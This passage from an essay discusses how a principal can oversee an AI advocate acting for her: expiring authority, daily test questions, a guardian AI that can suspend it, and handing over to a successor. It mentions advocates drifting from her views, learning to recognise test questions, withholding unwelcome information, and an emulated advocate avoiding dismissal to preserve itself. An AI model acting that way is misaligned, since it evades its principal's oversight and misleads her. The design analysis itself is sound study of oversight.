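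| Authority lasts (subjective) | Longest that drift can run | Time without an advocate if she is ill for a week |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 100 days | 600 days |
| 350 days | 350 days | 350 days |
| 700 days | 700 days | None |

A longer term means drift can continue for longer, but it also reduces the time the principal might have no advocate. A principal in poor health might therefore want a long term. Similarly, the Restatement allows human principals to use a written document to keep an agent's authority in force after they lose the capacity to act.

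She could soften the trade-off by letting only part of the authority expire. After 100 subjective days without renewal, the advocate might still speak, object and vote against changes to the existing rules, but it could no longer make agreements. An ill principal would then keep a defender, and an advocate that had drifted could do less harm.

A weakness of expiry, judging by Cardano's figures, is that someone who never bothers to change a representative might renew one just as automatically. Renewal would mean more if the software first showed her a question on which the advocate had recently taken a position, and revealed the advocate's answer only after she had given her own.

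Fan and colleagues also note that representatives may have less reason to vote well when their contracts are about to end, because few people will entrust tokens to them by then. That may not apply to an AI, but other members would have a reason to postpone making deals with an advocate whose authority might end soon.

### Suspension by test

A suspension can take effect much sooner than an expiry. Suppose that before the session the principal answers a large set of questions, and that once each subjective day the software puts one of them to the advocate in an ordinary conversation. A drifted advocate gives the wrong answer half the time. A faithful one does so 1% of the time, perhaps because the question is ambiguous. A suspension lasts until her next daily hour. The results depend heavily on how many failures in a row it takes to suspend the advocate:

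| Failures in a row needed | Average time to catch drift | Share of the session a faithful advocate spends suspended |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 subjective days | 37% |
| 2 | 6 subjective days | 0.5% |
| 3 | 14 subjective days | Less than 0.01% |

A rule that suspends the advocate after a single failure would suspend even a faithful one between most of the principal's visits. Requiring two failures in a row nearly eliminates these false suspensions and still catches drift in six days on average, compared with 450 days for weekly reviews.

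Real tests would do worse than the calculation suggests, because it treats failures as independent, and an advocate that misreads one question about fish will probably misread the next. The principal also can't write 3,000 questions in a few hours, so the software would have to reword old ones, and the advocate might learn to recognise them. If she changes her mind, some of her earlier answers become wrong, and the software would suspend an advocate whose answers match her new view. Above all, the tests can only catch drift on subjects she thought to ask about.

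### A guardian who can stop it

A guardian could catch some of the problems that the tests miss. This would be a person or an AI that could suspend the advocate but could not speak, vote or make agreements for the principal. It would have to follow the debate at full speed, so it would probably be an AI, such as the checker that already reads the whole record for her.

Some blockchain systems use emergency powers of this kind, because a thief can empty an account long before the members finish voting on a response. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) classifies these powers by who can use them and how much they stop. The power may belong to a few people with keys, an appointed committee or the whole membership, and it may halt an entire network or freeze a single account. In a review of 705 attacks and other exploits, containment time varied systematically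 with who held the power. Narrow interventions contained the damage at least as often as broad ones, and their median containment time was slightly shorter.

This suggests giving the guardian narrow powers. If the advocate seems to have drifted on fish, the guardian could suspend its authority to vote on fish and leave it free to argue about everything else. A mistaken suspension would do the principal much less harm. The comparison is limited, though, because theft is usually obvious once someone looks at the accounts, while a guardian may have to decide whether an advocate that changed its mind about fish has drifted or discovered something.

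Elem and Talmon warn that emergency powers tend to outlast emergencies. Israel, for example, has repeatedly renewed its general state of emergency since 1948. A guardian that could suspend an advocate indefinitely would in effect control the principal's representation. Each suspension should therefore end at the principal's next daily hour unless she extends it.

### When removal is too easy

A principal's opponents can also exploit any power to suspend an advocate quickly. Talmon and Elem worry that people might submit proposals when few others are voting. An opponent who could provoke a suspension would not have to wait for such a time. Just before a vote on the fish experiments, the opponent might send the guardian a misleading extract from something her advocate said. If she suspended the advocate, the vote would be over long before her next free hour.

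Postponing the vote would prevent this, but her own side could then get its advocate suspended to stall any vote it expected to lose. A better safeguard is a substitute that takes over her vote at once. The copy of the advocate saved on the first day could do this if the software had updated it with every change of view she had since approved. The copy would be less informed than the suspended advocate and probably a weaker debater, but an opponent would gain much less by triggering the suspension.

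Easy removal can also discourage honesty. Clause 7 of the mandate tells the advocate to begin each report with whatever the principal is most likely to dislike. If she dismisses every advocate that upsets her, she will eventually have one that doesn't, and she may be unable to tell whether it agrees with her or is withholding things she would dislike. An emulated advocate might have personal reasons to avoid dismissal, especially if it could be switched off afterwards. Even if an AI has none, a supplier that loses money with every recall has a reason to train its advocates to please their principals.

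Some delegates in Germany's Pirate Party, which let members delegate votes online and withdraw them at will, may have shown such caution. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015) found that a few "super-voters" received many delegations but often voted with the majority instead of using their full power to change results. The study concludes that they used their power wisely. They may equally have feared losing it, or have attracted delegations because they held popular views, and we can't tell which from their votes alone.

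Constant switching can also be a problem for the whole group. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) points out that when people can redelegate as often as they like, the process may never settle, because one person's change can give others a reason to change. Other members would also have little reason to spend months reaching an understanding with an advocate that might be replaced the next day.

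Some organisations protect their representatives for a fixed term instead. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) describes two whose members elect seven-person councils for six months and can't simply withdraw their votes from a councillor during that time. For an advocate running at 100 times human speed, six months would pass in less than two calendar days. The principal could promise her advocate a term of that length without giving up much, because with weekly reviews she would seldom have dismissed it sooner. She could still let the guardian suspend it for breaking the mandate, so the term would protect it only for saying things she doesn't want to hear.

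### What a successor takes over

Dismissing a representative before choosing another can delay decisions. Cardano's voters can remove its entire constitutional committee, but any decision that needs the committee's approval then has to wait until they elect a new one. Ballotpedia lists several ways that American states and cities replace recalled officials. Some elect a successor on the same day as the recall, some hold a later election, some appoint a replacement and some follow a fixed line of succession. A fixed line suits a slow principal best, because she can name the successor before the session and nobody has to wait for her.

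The software that runs the session should itself transfer control of her vote to the successor immediately. In the two organisations with elected councils, the outgoing members have to transfer control of a shared digital wallet to the new ones. That works only if they cooperate, and Trist would not have. On Cardano, a change of representative can take up to five days to affect voting power, which would be another 500 subjective days in a deliberation at 100 times human speed.

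Catching up takes longer. If an emulated successor takes over on day 20, the members have already produced 432 million words. Reading at ordinary human speed for 16 subjective hours a day, the successor would need nearly 19 calendar days to get through them all, and would finish about nine days after the session ended. An AI could read much faster, but it would have to summarize what it read and might lose something important.

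The second advocate that the principal built to check the first would be a good successor, since it can follow the debate silently from the start. She would then need a new checker. If the second advocate comes from a rival company, that company would profit from a recall, so she shouldn't take the second advocate's complaints as proof that the first had drifted.

A successor should start with the principal's mandate, her original answers and a list of the changes she has approved. The old advocate's notes are the quickest way to learn who promised what, but the successor would pick up any slant in them, as would happen between short-lived copies. It can take the promises and votes from the official record, and consult the notes only when the record is unclear.

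The old advocate's valid promises stay in force because they belong to the principal. The successor can ask the other members to release her from them, but it will usually have to offer something in return. She may therefore lose twice from the same drift, through what the old advocate gave away and what the new one gives up to get it back.

The recalled advocate also knows the principal's secrets, including how far she was willing to compromise. Under the Restatement, an agent's duty not to assist a principal's competitors ends with the relationship, but the duty not to use or reveal her confidential information continues. A human lawyer who changes sides can't forget what a former client said, but an AI's supplier can seal the old advocate's memory so that none of it reaches an opponent's advocate running on the same model. The supplier shouldn't delete the memory, because the principal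 may later decide that the advocate was right about the fish and need to know how it reached that conclusion.
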